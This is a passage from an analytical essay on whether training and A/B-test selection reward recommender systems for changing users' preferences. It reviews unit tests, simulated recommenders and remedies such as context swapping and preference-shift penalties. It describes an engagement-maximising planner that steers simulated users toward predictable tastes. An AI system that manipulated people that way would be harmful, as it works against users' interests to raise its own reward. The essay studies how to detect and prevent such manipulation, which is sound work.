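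It's less clear whether the cooperation lasts. Banchio and Mantegazza assume that the learning rate shrinks towards zero. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, kept it fixed and proved that, with rare but persistent exploration, two learners defect almost all the time in the long run, though getting there can take an enormous number of steps. Their simulations also showed much less cooperation with a discount factor of 0.01 than with one of 0.99, unless cooperation was nearly as profitable as defection. A discount factor of zero is therefore unfavourable to cooperation, which may be why Krueger and colleagues had to arrange the starting conditions.

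They extended their runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still saw cooperation, though they say they haven't proved it is permanent. Xu and Zhao's theorem doesn't settle whether it is, because the learners in the test averaged all their past rewards, so each new reward counted for less than the one before.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this switching rather than steady cooperation. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. They showed that a learner that works by estimating values can't converge to a policy unless the policy is "ratifiable", meaning that its actions are the best available given that the learner follows it. The test doesn't quite match their setting, since its rewards depend on the previous action and not on the policy. But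 steady cooperation would clearly fail their condition, because a learner that always cooperates could gain half a point by defecting.

The problem comes from updating only the estimate for the action taken. Xu and Zhao proved that defection becomes the only lasting outcome if both learners update their estimates for both actions at every step, using what the other action would have earned. In the test against one's own past, such a learner would compare the two actions within one row of the table, where defection is always half a point ahead.

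In language models too, the form of the loss is a poor guide to what training rewards, although this case doesn't involve selection or changing anyone's behaviour. The loss is myopic in that it scores each prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. But as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, the network reuses its internal results from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Training is therefore not entirely myopic, because it adjusts the earlier computations to help with the later predictions too, and optimises accuracy over the whole sequence.

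### What a unit test measures

The unit tests are good evidence that the mechanism is possible, because the same learner, with the same loss or reward, can pass without an outer loop and fail with one. Influence was easy in both tests, so learners trained the ordinary way passed only because the training method kept the incentive hidden.

We can't tell from these experiments how likely the mechanism is in a real recommender. Krueger and colleagues built the influence into the environment, where it works every time, takes effect on the next step and produces a large gain in reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, that gain is twice the immediate loss. Real users may react slowly or weakly, and a short test could then miss the benefit, as in the worked example. Each learner also had its own environment, so it received the whole benefit of its influence. On a real platform, many models may affect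 the same person.

The tests also don't apply directly to finished systems. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the designers, points out that they evaluate learning algorithms, not trained models. To run the prisoner's dilemma on a trained language model, researchers would have to explain the goal in a prompt, and the result might depend on the wording. A model that cooperated might also just be imitating text in which people cooperate. To apply the test to a recommender, engineers would therefore have to examine the whole process that produces it, including how they choose between versions.

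### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call context swapping. They run several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner improves the conditions in one copy, the benefit goes to another learner because the first has already moved.

This reverses the ranking that made selection favour cooperation. Suppose half of the learners always cooperate and half always defect. If they stay put, the cooperators earn 0 per step and the defectors −1/2. If they move around, each learner is as likely to arrive after a cooperator as after a defector, so the cooperators earn −1/2 on average and the defectors 0. Because population-based training ranks learners against each other, a cooperator that moves around helps a competitor overtake it.

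The method requires that the copies don't affect one another. There must also be more learners than steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A standard A/B test instead keeps each user with one version, so a version that changed a user can still benefit from that change when the company compares results.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. With swapping, Q-learning did not fail in any of the runs that Krueger and colleagues report. But with a population of 10 and an interval of one step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because repeated copying soon makes the members of a small population alike. A learner that moves to a new environment may then take over from a near-copy of itself, which would restore the correlation that swapping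 is meant to break. Context swapping worked less well in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built next, where the copies of the environment came to contain different users.

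## Two simulated recommenders: one selected for accuracy, one that plans ahead

The unit tests have no users, so they can't show how selection would affect an audience. To study that, Krueger and colleagues simulated a small news site whose readers change in response to what they see. They ran the same recommender with and without population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best.

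### A news site with ten types of reader

The site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a loyalty, which determines how often readers of that type visit, and an interest in each type of article, which determines what they click on. Each step of the simulation works like this:

1. The simulation draws a reader at random. Loyal types are more likely to come up.
2. The recommender sees the reader's type and computes the chance that the reader will click on each type of article. It draws one article type according to these chances and puts it at the top of the page.
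3. The reader clicks on an article.
4. The loyalty and interests of that reader type change in response to the top article.

The recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Ordinary training adjusts it to predict clicks.

Write *g*(*x*) for the loyalty of reader type *x*, and *W*(*x*, *y*) for its interest in article type *y*. The simulation turns both into probabilities with a function called softmax. The chance that the next reader is of type *x* is e^*g*(*x*) divided by the sum of that expression over all ten reader types. The chance that she clicks on *y* is e^*W*(*x*, *y*) divided by the sum over all ten article types. If the recommender puts article type *a* on top, the updates are

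*g*(*x*) ← *g*(*x*) + 0.03 × *W*(*x*, *a*)

*W*(*x*, *a*) ← *W*(*x*, *a*) + 0.003.

The simulation then rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1. An increase in one interest therefore shrinks the others.

In these equations, the top article affects only later visits and clicks, not the current click, so ordinary training can't reward the recommender for influencing readers.

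The loyalty update represents self-selection, the tendency to seek out things that fit one's existing preferences. Readers come back more often if they like what they find at the top of the page and less often if they dislike it. The interest update represents the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it before. In experiments that Krueger and colleagues cite, a single exposure to a news story produced this effect, and further exposures strengthened it. The effect was absent only for extremely implausible claims, such as that the world is a perfect cube.

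The interest update goes well beyond this evidence. The experiments measured belief in a particular story, while the simulation raises interest in every article of the same type. Krueger and colleagues write only that belief "presumably" raises later interest. Their rule also doesn't account for boredom, since interest in a topic rises every time it appears at the top. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

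### One update by hand

All ten reader types are equally loyal, so each makes up 10% of visits. Suppose one type has an interest of 0.6 in sport, 0.8 in politics and 0 in everything else. Readers of this type click on sport 15.12% of the time and on politics 18.47%. One of them arrives, and the recommender puts a sports article on top.

The type's loyalty rises by 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018, which raises its share of visits from 10% to 10.16%. Its interest in sport rises to 0.603. Rescaling then lowers that to 0.6019 and lowers its interest in politics from 0.8 to 0.7986. On the next visit, the chance of a click on sport is 15.15%.

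Each update has little effect, but the effects add up. If the recommender showed this type sport on every visit, the type's interest in sport would take about 260 visits to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. By then its loyalty would have risen by about 6, and this type would make up 98% of the audience if the other nine had stayed as they were. At these rates, the site can lose almost all of its other readers before the remaining readers' tastes change much.

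### What selection changed

Krueger and colleagues gave each of 20 learners its own copy of the site, and every site started with the same readers. In the runs with selection, they replaced the four least accurate learners every ten steps with copies of the four most accurate. The readers were not copied, so each new learner had to predict the readers of the learner it replaced. They ran 20 trials and used the same random seeds with and without selection.

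Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and moved those interests further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically ended up with only one reader type.

This doesn't yet show that selection favoured recommenders because they changed their readers. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the simulation so that readers change whatever the recommender does. An accurate recommender also tends to change its audience faster than an inaccurate one, because it more often puts something the reader likes at the top, which brings her back. Selection could therefore speed up the change just by producing better predictors.

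For a fairer test, Krueger and colleagues compared equally accurate learners. The recommenders produced by selection changed their readers less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

This comparison is the best evidence in the simulation for the paper's theory, but it doesn't account for time. Changes in readers build up over time, and the two groups reach a given accuracy at different times. Learners under selection pass through the low accuracies early, when their readers have had little time to change, which might explain why they caused less change at those accuracies. A comparison that held both accuracy and time fixed would be more convincing.

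The results kept the same general pattern only if the reader types started out about equally common and the loyalty rate was higher than the interest rate. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a recommender's predictions for one type of reader remain correct when that type displaces the others, but it has to learn new predictions when tastes change. If tastes change too quickly, a recommender may lose the benefit before selection can act on it. Nobody knows which rate is higher on a real platform, and the two are hard to compare even in the simulation because they act on different quantities.

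Context swapping, the remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment, had worked in the unit tests. Here it made little difference to how fast or how far readers changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues had expected problems, because a recommender that suits the readers of one copy may predict badly in the next.

### Accuracies that the equations don't allow

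The 60% threshold does not fit the equations as printed. Because the squares of a reader's interests must add up to 1, no reader can prefer one type of article by very much. The most predictable reader possible has an interest of about 0.95 in one type and −0.11 in each of the other nine. The chance that she clicks on her favourite is then

e^0.95 / (e^0.95 + 9 × e^−0.11) ≈ 0.24.

A recommender that always named her favourite would be right 24% of the time, and no change in the mix of readers could raise that figure. Krueger and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, in September 2020, so there are no revised equations that might explain the difference.

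The equations also make the least predictable reader more loyal than one of the most predictable, which is the opposite of the effect the simulation is supposed to illustrate. A reader who is equally interested in everything has an interest of 0.32 in each type of article, so her loyalty rises by about 0.0095 on every visit. A reader who is interested in only one type gains 0.03 when that type is at the top and nothing otherwise. If the recommender predicts her perfectly and draws the top article from its predictions, her favourite comes up 23% of the time and she gains 0.007 per visit on average.

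Both problems would disappear if clicks depended more strongly on interests. Multiplying every interest by 2.5 before applying softmax would allow an accuracy of 60%, and the reader with a single interest would then gain about 0.017 per visit. The program that Krueger and colleagues ran may have included something like this. The comparison between runs with and without selection probably still holds, since both presumably used the same program. But the reported accuracies can't come from the printed equations, and finding the actual threshold would take a new run.

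### Learning from logs how people change

Krueger and colleagues could write down the rules for how their simulated readers change. A company doesn't know these rules for its own users, but it has logs of what they saw and chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a way to learn the rules from such logs, so that a company could estimate how a new recommender would change people before launching it.

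The difficulty is that a log contains choices but not preferences. Their method gets around this by assuming a formula for how people choose. An item's value to a user depends on how well it matches her current preferences, and she is more likely to choose items of higher value. Training then works as follows:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her preferences at the next step, as a probability distribution.
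2. The choice formula turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list of items.
3. Training compares the prediction with her actual pick and adjusts the network.

To do well at this, the network has to learn how preferences respond to what people see. Engineers can then use it to test a recommender that no real user has tried. The new recommender produces a list, the network predicts a choice, and the program adds both to the user's history and repeats the process. Engineers average many such runs to get the forecast.

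Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. On 2,500 other histories, it estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It still did well when they gave it a somewhat wrong formula for how users choose. It could also forecast how preferences would change under a recommender that showed items at random, although half of its training histories came from a recommender that behaved similarly.

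The choice formula is the weakest part of the method. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can lead to the same choices, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them. They also acknowledge that their "preferences" describe only what a person does from moment to moment, which may differ from what she wants in the long run. For example, a log might look the same for a user who has come to love short videos and one who wishes she could stop watching them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes two ways behaviour can mislead a recommender. People may spend a lot of time on content with little long-term value to them, and some engage selectively to steer what the system shows them.

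### A recommender that plans

Carroll and colleagues then compared a myopic recommender with one that plans. In their simulation, every taste and every item is a point on a circle, measured in degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on the opposite side.

The users start with tastes around 130°. They tend to adopt whatever tastes the feed seems likely to satisfy, a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also overestimate how much they will see of whatever is already common. If 60% of the current feed is about cooking and 40% about travel, a user expects cooking to make up about 77% of the next one.

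People in two regions of the circle choose less randomly. Suppose a user can pick either an item that matches her taste perfectly or one at a right angle to it. At 80° she picks the match about 73% of the time, and at 270° about 98%. A recommender can therefore get more engagement, meaning more value from the items people choose, by moving users to 270°. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation this way to give the recommender an incentive to make users more predictable. In the simulation, predictable users are also the most engaged, which needn't be true on a real feed.

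Both recommenders used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement. The myopic one had a discount factor of zero and the planner had one of 0.99, so engagement ten steps later still counted about 90% as much as immediate engagement for the planner.

The planner moved users far from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. When a recommender showed items at random, users drifted the other way, towards 80°. The planner's average total engagement was 7.49, 31% higher than the myopic recommender's 5.71.

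The myopic recommender's result is a case of drift, since the experiment had no outer loop. The items that got the most engagement at each step also happened to change users' tastes.

### Which changes are acceptable

Carroll and colleagues chose two kinds of preference change that they considered fairly safe and measured how far a recommender departs from them, instead of trying to define a bad change. One is no change at all, which means judging everything by the user's initial tastes. The other, which they call the "natural" shift, is the change that would occur under a recommender that shows items at random.

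They measure the distance by how much a user would have valued the items she chose if she had the safe tastes. Suppose a planner has moved a user from 130° to 270° and now shows her items at 270°. With her present tastes, each item is worth 1. With her initial tastes, it would have been worth cos 140° = −0.77, and with the tastes she might have developed under a random feed, say 80°, cos 190° = −0.98. The total is −0.75. If the recommender had left her at 130° and shown her items at 130°, the three values would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

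Training a recommender to maximise this total penalises it for changing people in ways that their other possible selves would dislike. In the version that Carroll and colleagues tested, all three values had equal weight. These are the results when both training and evaluation used the true rules of preference change:

| Recommender | Value by present tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Total |
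|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planner earned the most engagement but had the lowest total. Adding a penalty gave it the highest total and cut its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, the lowest of any recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which might matter to a company that sells advertising.

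A company would have to use rules learned from logs instead of the true ones, so Carroll and colleagues trained two more planners, one with the penalty and one without, entirely on users simulated by the learned model. The one with the penalty did almost as well as before, with a true total of 15.52. Totals estimated with the learned model were also much higher for both planners with the penalty than for both without it, so a company could have used them to tell which planners to avoid.

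But the method made the bad planners look much better than they were. For the planner trained on simulated users without a penalty, it estimated a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. For the unpenalised planner in the table, it estimated a value of 2.05 by random-feed tastes, when the true value was −1.09. Carroll and colleagues warn that forecasts can become less accurate when a new recommender puts users in situations unlike those in the logs. A planner that changes people a great deal is likely to do this, so the method may be least reliable for the planners a company most needs to check.

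Deciding which changes count as safe is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Judging changes against users' initial tastes treats every change as suspect, even discovering a new kind of music. It also requires knowing what those tastes were, and by the time a company starts to measure them, its earlier recommenders may already have changed them. Carroll and colleagues suggest inferring a user's initial tastes from later behaviour. When they used this method to estimate how a user's tastes would have developed under a different recommender, the estimates were somewhat less accurate than their ordinary forecasts.

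The random feed is meant to approximate having no recommender. The paper's ideal was a user who could consider everything available and then decide for herself how to change, but no such user exists to supply the data. A random feed is a poor substitute because it still changes people, in a direction that depends on what is available. In the simulation, items are spread evenly around the circle, but on a real platform a random sample might consist largely of spam and posts written to rank well under the previous recommender. It is hard to see why the tastes people would develop from such a feed should count as natural.

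The ranking of the four recommenders stays the same if we add only one of the two safe values to engagement. But if each safe value had less than about a sixth of the weight of engagement, the planner without a penalty would rank first. Carroll and colleagues describe their mixture of measures as a hedge and don't claim that the weights are correct.

Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people without adding an incentive to keep them the same. They point out that a recommender with the second incentive might resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues use has this problem whenever someone changes her mind for a good reason but the change isn't among those counted as safe. Removing the incentive to change people avoids this problem, but users can still drift, as they do with the myopic recommender.

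### What planning adds to selection

Selection can only choose among existing versions of a recommender. In the news simulation, it used only one accuracy measurement per recommender every ten steps, then copied whole recommenders, including any behaviors that had nothing to do with their success. A planner gets feedback after every recommendation, so it can learn from a single user's history and adjust its recommendations for each kind of user separately.

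Planning also helps when the benefits come late. In the worked example with a slow user, a better model had a higher loss than its rival for the first fifteen rounds, so a short test would have eliminated it. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 still values a reward fifteen steps away at about 86% of its full value, and it doesn't have to beat a rival in the meantime.

But planning has no effect on people whose tastes don't respond to what they see. The reward, not the planning, determines the direction in which people change. Because the planner in the simulation was trained on engagement, it moved users to a region where they were predictable and highly engaged.

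Planning can also help a recommender avoid changing users' tastes. With the same penalty, the planner scored 6.21 when judged by users' initial tastes, while the myopic recommender scored 3.61. A myopic recommender can avoid items that a user's earlier self would have disliked, but its training doesn't reward it for avoiding items that would change the user later.

We can't tell from the two simulations whether planning or selection influences real users more strongly. The simulations use different rewards and different rules for how people change, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

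A company can also combine selection and planning by training several planners and keeping the one that does best in a test. If the test measured only engagement, the company would keep the planner that scored 7.49 and discard the one that scored 5.28, which engineers had trained not to change people.

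## What A/B tests on real platforms select for

Whether real launches reward recommenders for changing people depends on what companies measure, how long they measure it and which users they include.

### From logs to launch

Engineers usually start by checking a new model's predictions against logs. If the model does well, they run an A/B test on some of the users, and if it wins, they release it to everyone. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) quotes a case study in which Netflix follows this sequence.

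Accuracy matters most when engineers check a model against logs. According to Spotify's *The Rise (and Lessons Learned) of ML Models to Personalize Content*, its engineers typically use normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives a model more credit the nearer it puts relevant items to the top of a list. Spotify uses offline measures like this as a proxy for the live results that it can't get from A/B tests, so even at this stage accuracy is partly a substitute for a measure of what users will do.

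Platforms report live results in terms of user behaviour, and none of the results below is an improvement in accuracy. Meta (2026) reports a 5% rise in ad clicks among targeted users and a 3% rise in conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) from a new model for ranking Instagram ads, launched in late 2025. An older Meta post says improved algorithms contributed to a 15% increase in watch time in Facebook's Reels video player, and that users skipped and hid fewer videos. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a live experiment on 24 million Pinterest users that measured long-term retention, or how many users keep coming back.

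### Engagement tests and predictable users

The main objection to applying Krueger and colleagues' theory to platforms is that, if live trials reward engagement, selection purely for accuracy happens only at the offline stage, where users can't respond. The offline check can even eliminate a model that would do better live by changing users, like the candidate in the worked example that predicted a 70% click rate.

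Selecting for clicks can also favour versions under which users are harder to predict. The lowest possible loss on an item is *q*(1 − *q*), which rises with the click rate *q* until *q* reaches 50%. If a new version raises the click rate from 1% to 1.1%, this loss rises from 0.0099 to about 0.0109.

However, a ranking system can turn some kinds of predictability into clicks, so the objection is not decisive. Suppose that one available post in ten is about cooking. Anna clicks on 1% of posts whatever they are about, while Ben clicks on 10% of cooking posts and nothing else. On a random selection of posts, both would click 1% of the time, but Ben would be slightly more predictable, with a lowest possible loss of 0.009 compared with Anna's 0.0099. The recommender can get ten times as many clicks from Ben by filling his feed with cooking posts, but it can't do much to raise Anna's click rate.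 A version that made people like Anna more like Ben would therefore do very well in a test that measured clicks.

Engineers who looked only at live loss would get the opposite impression. Ben's loss on a feed full of cooking posts is 0.09 per item, far higher than Anna's, because he is now seeing posts he might click on. The engineers would have to test him on the same selection of posts before and after to find out whether he has become more predictable.

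Retention and predictability can also rise together. If someone who opens an app on 90% of days starts to open it on 95%, the lowest possible loss in predicting her visits falls from 0.09 to 0.0475. For someone who opens it on 10% of days, more frequent visits would raise that loss. These examples don't show how often retention and predictability rise together.

### Five conditions

For a live test to favour a version because it makes users more predictable, five things must be true:

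1. The versions differ in how they affect users.
2. Each effect stays mostly within the group that received the version.
3. The test lasts long enough for the effect to appear.
4. The metric that decides the launch improves as a result.
5. The winning version continues to have the effect after launch.

Each condition is needed because a test compares scores. If both versions change people equally, or if the change spreads from one group to the other, both scores move and the difference between them disappears. A change can't affect the result if it appears after the test ends or if the metric doesn't measure it. If the winner stops changing people once it is live, later rounds of selection can't add to its effect.

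Versions differ in what they show people. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports that clicks and saves fell by more than 1% when Pinterest made its recommendations more diverse. A company that judged launches by clicks and saves alone would have kept the less diverse version. But this result doesn't show that a less diverse feed narrows people's interests, so the first condition is plausible, not established.

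A standard A/B test mostly meets the second condition because it keeps each user on one version. Some effects still spread between the groups, for example when a user sends a video to a friend in the other group.

It is much harder to say whether tests last long enough. Of the published evaluations that Ma lists, one reports results for only the first week, while another covers 150 days. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that there is little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to "take hold" or how long its effects last. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a two-week test is long enough to measure those effects.

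### A slow change in a short test

An invented example shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose that every user clicks on half of the items she sees, and that a new version moves 2% of the original users each month to a click rate of 80%. The lowest possible loss for each user who changes falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a difference of 0.09. After two weeks, 1% of users have changed, so the average loss has fallen by

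0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009.

| Time since the test began | Users changed | Fall in average loss | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | 0.0009 | 50.3% |
| One month | 2% | 0.0018 | 50.6% |
| Six months | 12% | 0.0108 | 53.6% |

The fall in loss is twelve times as large at the end of six months as at the end of two weeks. If engineers averaged the results over the whole test instead, the differences would be about half as large.

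The loss falls this much only if the recommender can identify which users have changed. Suppose after two weeks it has learned only the new average and predicts a 50.3% chance of a click for everyone. The loss then falls by 0.000009, a hundredth of the figure in the table. A test judged by accuracy would therefore need to last long enough for users to change and for the model to learn which ones did.

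Clicks rise whether or not the model identifies the users who have changed. Two weeks into the test, users of the new version click 0.6% more often than the others, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. With a million users in each group, each shown one item, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 points, so a large platform could easily detect the difference.

Now suppose the version moves the same users from 50% down to 20%. They become just as predictable as in the previous example, so every loss in the table stays the same. But the click rate after two weeks is 49.7%, so a company that launches whichever version gets more clicks will reject this one.

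### Copying a model or adopting a design

When a company launches the winning model, it copies that model's parameters, as in population-based training. But it then keeps retraining the model on new data, which can undo the effect of selection, as happened in the worked example with one user.

Retraining doesn't change the model's design, which includes the information it uses, the behaviour it predicts and the weight the platform gives to each prediction. If a version won because it gave more weight to watch time, that weight stays until someone changes it. An effect on users that comes from the winner's design can therefore persist through retraining, while one that arose by chance during training may disappear within a few updates.

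Engineers also choose most of the designs they test, whereas population-based training varies its settings at random. Engineers can reject a winning design if they dislike how it got its score. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) found that people who build recommenders rely heavily on quantitative metrics to evaluate them, which suggests that a good score often strongly influences their choice. But a company that needs weeks to compare two designs gets far fewer rounds of selection than the learners in the unit tests, which could complete a round every few steps.

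### Reassigning users between tests

In context swapping, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own influence. Companies may already be doing a weak form of this unintentionally if they assign users to new random groups for each short test. The users whom one version changed are then spread evenly across the groups in the next test, so they improve every version's results equally.

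In the invented example, a company could run thirteen two-week tests of the same version in six months, with new groups each time. No single test would show a fall in loss of more than 0.0009 due to changes in users. If the company kept the same groups for all six months, the fall would reach 0.0108. Short tests with new groups would therefore hide much of the incentive to change people that a test with long-running groups would reveal. This is an inference from how context swapping works, and it hasn't been tested on a platform. Short tests are also an imperfect match for context swapping, because each user still spends two weeks with one version, which may be long enough for a fast change to affect the score.

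Long tests are still worth running. *Practitioners Versus Users* recommends longer investigations because people's needs and habits change over time, and a short study can miss what eventually drives them away. A company might choose winners by short tests and use long-running test groups only to reject versions that harm people. This would detect slow harms without rewarding versions that slowly change users in ways that raise engagement.

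### Shared training data

In most A/B tests, both versions learn from the same pool of data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. If one version tries out unfamiliar videos and finds some that people like, the other version can start recommending them too, without showing its own users the videos that failed.

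The direction of the bias depends on which version produces the more useful data. In the simplest form of their model, where both versions benefit equally from any given data, the error in the new version's measured advantage is

overlap × (usefulness of the old version's data − usefulness of the new version's data).

The overlap is the extent to which data about one group of users helps a recommender serve the other group. A new version that produces better data than the old one will look worse in the test than it is, because the old version also benefits from that data.

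Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items and compared four ways of recommending, including a random one. In the worst cases, the simulated A/B test overstated how often users would accept a version's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. They also studied a live test in which users in some countries saw more recently published content. Users in other countries with similar viewing habits also started to watch more recent content, even though their version hadn't changed. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

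In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) shows how the same problem can arise from a small change to a ranking formula. A video platform might rank videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: whether someone will finish a video and how long she will watch it. If a new version gives more weight to viewing time, its users see more long videos. Both versions then train on data that contain more long videos, which can change the predictions for both groups.

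Si proposes training a separate model to estimate the probability that each record came from the new version's group, then using that estimate to weight the records when training each version. Suppose the groups are the same size and a certain kind of record has a 75% chance of coming from the new version's group. It counts 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times when training the new version and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times when training the old one. In theory, each version then learns as if everyone were using it. In Si's simulations, this reduced the bias.

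A simpler method is to train each version only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues found that this also reduces symbiosis bias, but it gives each version less data to learn from, which may reduce one version's performance more than the other's.

Shared data probably make changing users more rewarding relative to learning about them. Anything useful that one version learns, its rival can learn from the same data, but most of the benefit from changing users' tastes stays with the version's own group. The country test suggests that some influence also spreads, since people outside the test countries began to see different content. This is also an inference, and the size of the effect is unknown.

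Separating the data would remove this imbalance, but it would also help a version benefit from the changes it causes, because only that version would learn from the users it had changed. Brennan and colleagues want a test to include the feedback between a version and its own users and exclude only the feedback between versions. That is the right aim for predicting what will happen after launch. But context swapping works by breaking the link between a recommender and the users it has changed, and the test they want keeps that link. Making a test more accurate can therefore also increase how much a version gains from changing people.

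### The incumbent's advantage

New versions also face a disadvantage in A/B tests because the rest of the platform has adapted to the old version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe this problem in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. A test usually gives the new version only a small share of users, so creators have little reason to adapt to it, new items may not reach enough people to become popular, and most of the training data still come from the old version. The test therefore tends to underestimate how well the new version would perform if everyone used it.

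The live evidence consists of two kinds of case. A redesign of thumbnails, the small pictures that represent items in a feed, had no significant effect in tests before launch, but the company launched it to different groups of users in two phases and measured a gain after each. Changes to ranking objectives or to the weights in a model's loss function showed small gains in tests and consistently larger gains after launch.

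Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other things may have changed between the test and the later measurements. The pattern is still interesting because later results would normally look worse than the test results. A company usually launches the versions that did best in tests, and some of them will have done well partly by luck.

This bias slows selection of every kind, including any selection for predictable users. It may also preserve changes in users that have already happened. If people have grown used to what the current recommender shows them, a new version is tested on users whose tastes suit the old one. The new version might do just as well after a few months, but a short test would lead the company to keep the old one.

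### Changes in who stays

A short test can also give the wrong answer because the mix of users takes time to change. Ma, who works at Yelp, built a theoretical model in which new users join in every period and existing users may leave. Poor recommendations make users more likely to leave, and some users are more likely to leave than others for reasons the platform can't observe. Eventually users of each kind leave as fast as they join, and the mix stops changing.

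In one of Ma's examples, the platform can distinguish two groups of users. Recommendation quality, which could be something like a click rate, is 75% for one group and 25% for the other. A new version lowers the first figure to about 70% and raises the second to about 44%. These are the average quality, the share of users who leave in each period and the number of users, worked out from Ma's equations:

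| | Average quality | Leaving per period | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 62.5% | 14.1% | 100 |
| New version in a one-period test | 63.7% | 13.6% | not yet affected |
| New version in the long run | 61.1% | 14.6% | 96 |

The new version eventually leaves the platform with fewer users and worse average quality, even though it looks better on quality and retention in the test. Quality improves much more for the badly served users, and fewer of them leave almost immediately. The well-served users become only slightly more likely to leave, but there are many of them, and the losses build up slowly. If the platform gives the new version to everyone, the number of users rises at first and falls below its old level only in the seventh period.

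The bias has no fixed direction. A short test can favour a version that will shrink the user base or reject one that would enlarge it. But a short test also makes it harder for a version to benefit from driving away unpredictable users, because few of them will have left by the time the company compares results. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the audience could narrow to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. A test that ended after the first few steps would miss nearly all of that narrowing.

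Ma's result is purely theoretical, and real platforms may change their recommenders too often for the mix of users to settle. The result also doesn't apply to services that people can't easily leave.

When users leave, the effect on a version's score depends on whether the company still counts them. In the earlier example, half of the users click on 50% of items and half on 10%. If the users who click less leave, the average among active users rises from 30 to 50 clicks per 100 items, but the average loss also rises, from 0.17 to 0.25. A company that measured clicks only among active users might therefore reward a version for losing its more predictable users. Counting everyone who was in the group at the start avoids this.

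### Surveys as prediction targets

Platforms have begun to train recommenders on what people say about posts as well as on what they do. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta converts the ratings to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict these answers from the main recommender's existing predictions and some extra information. The small model's output is one of several inputs to the final ranking. It modestly raises videos predicted to match a user's interests and lowers those predicted not to match.

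Social Media Today reported that this raised the match with users' interests from 48.3% to more than 70%. The two figures come from different measures in Meta's post:

| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos predicted to match, the share that did | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy: the share of all predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Recall: of the videos that did match, the share the model found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

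All of these measure how well the model predicts survey answers, not what share of the feed matches people's interests. Meta tested the feed itself in an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved.

Other researchers at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Retentive Relevance*) asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers predicted next-day return better than likes and other engagement did, and better than surveys about whether a video matched people's interests or was worth their time. When the company used predictions of these answers in its ranking, A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention.

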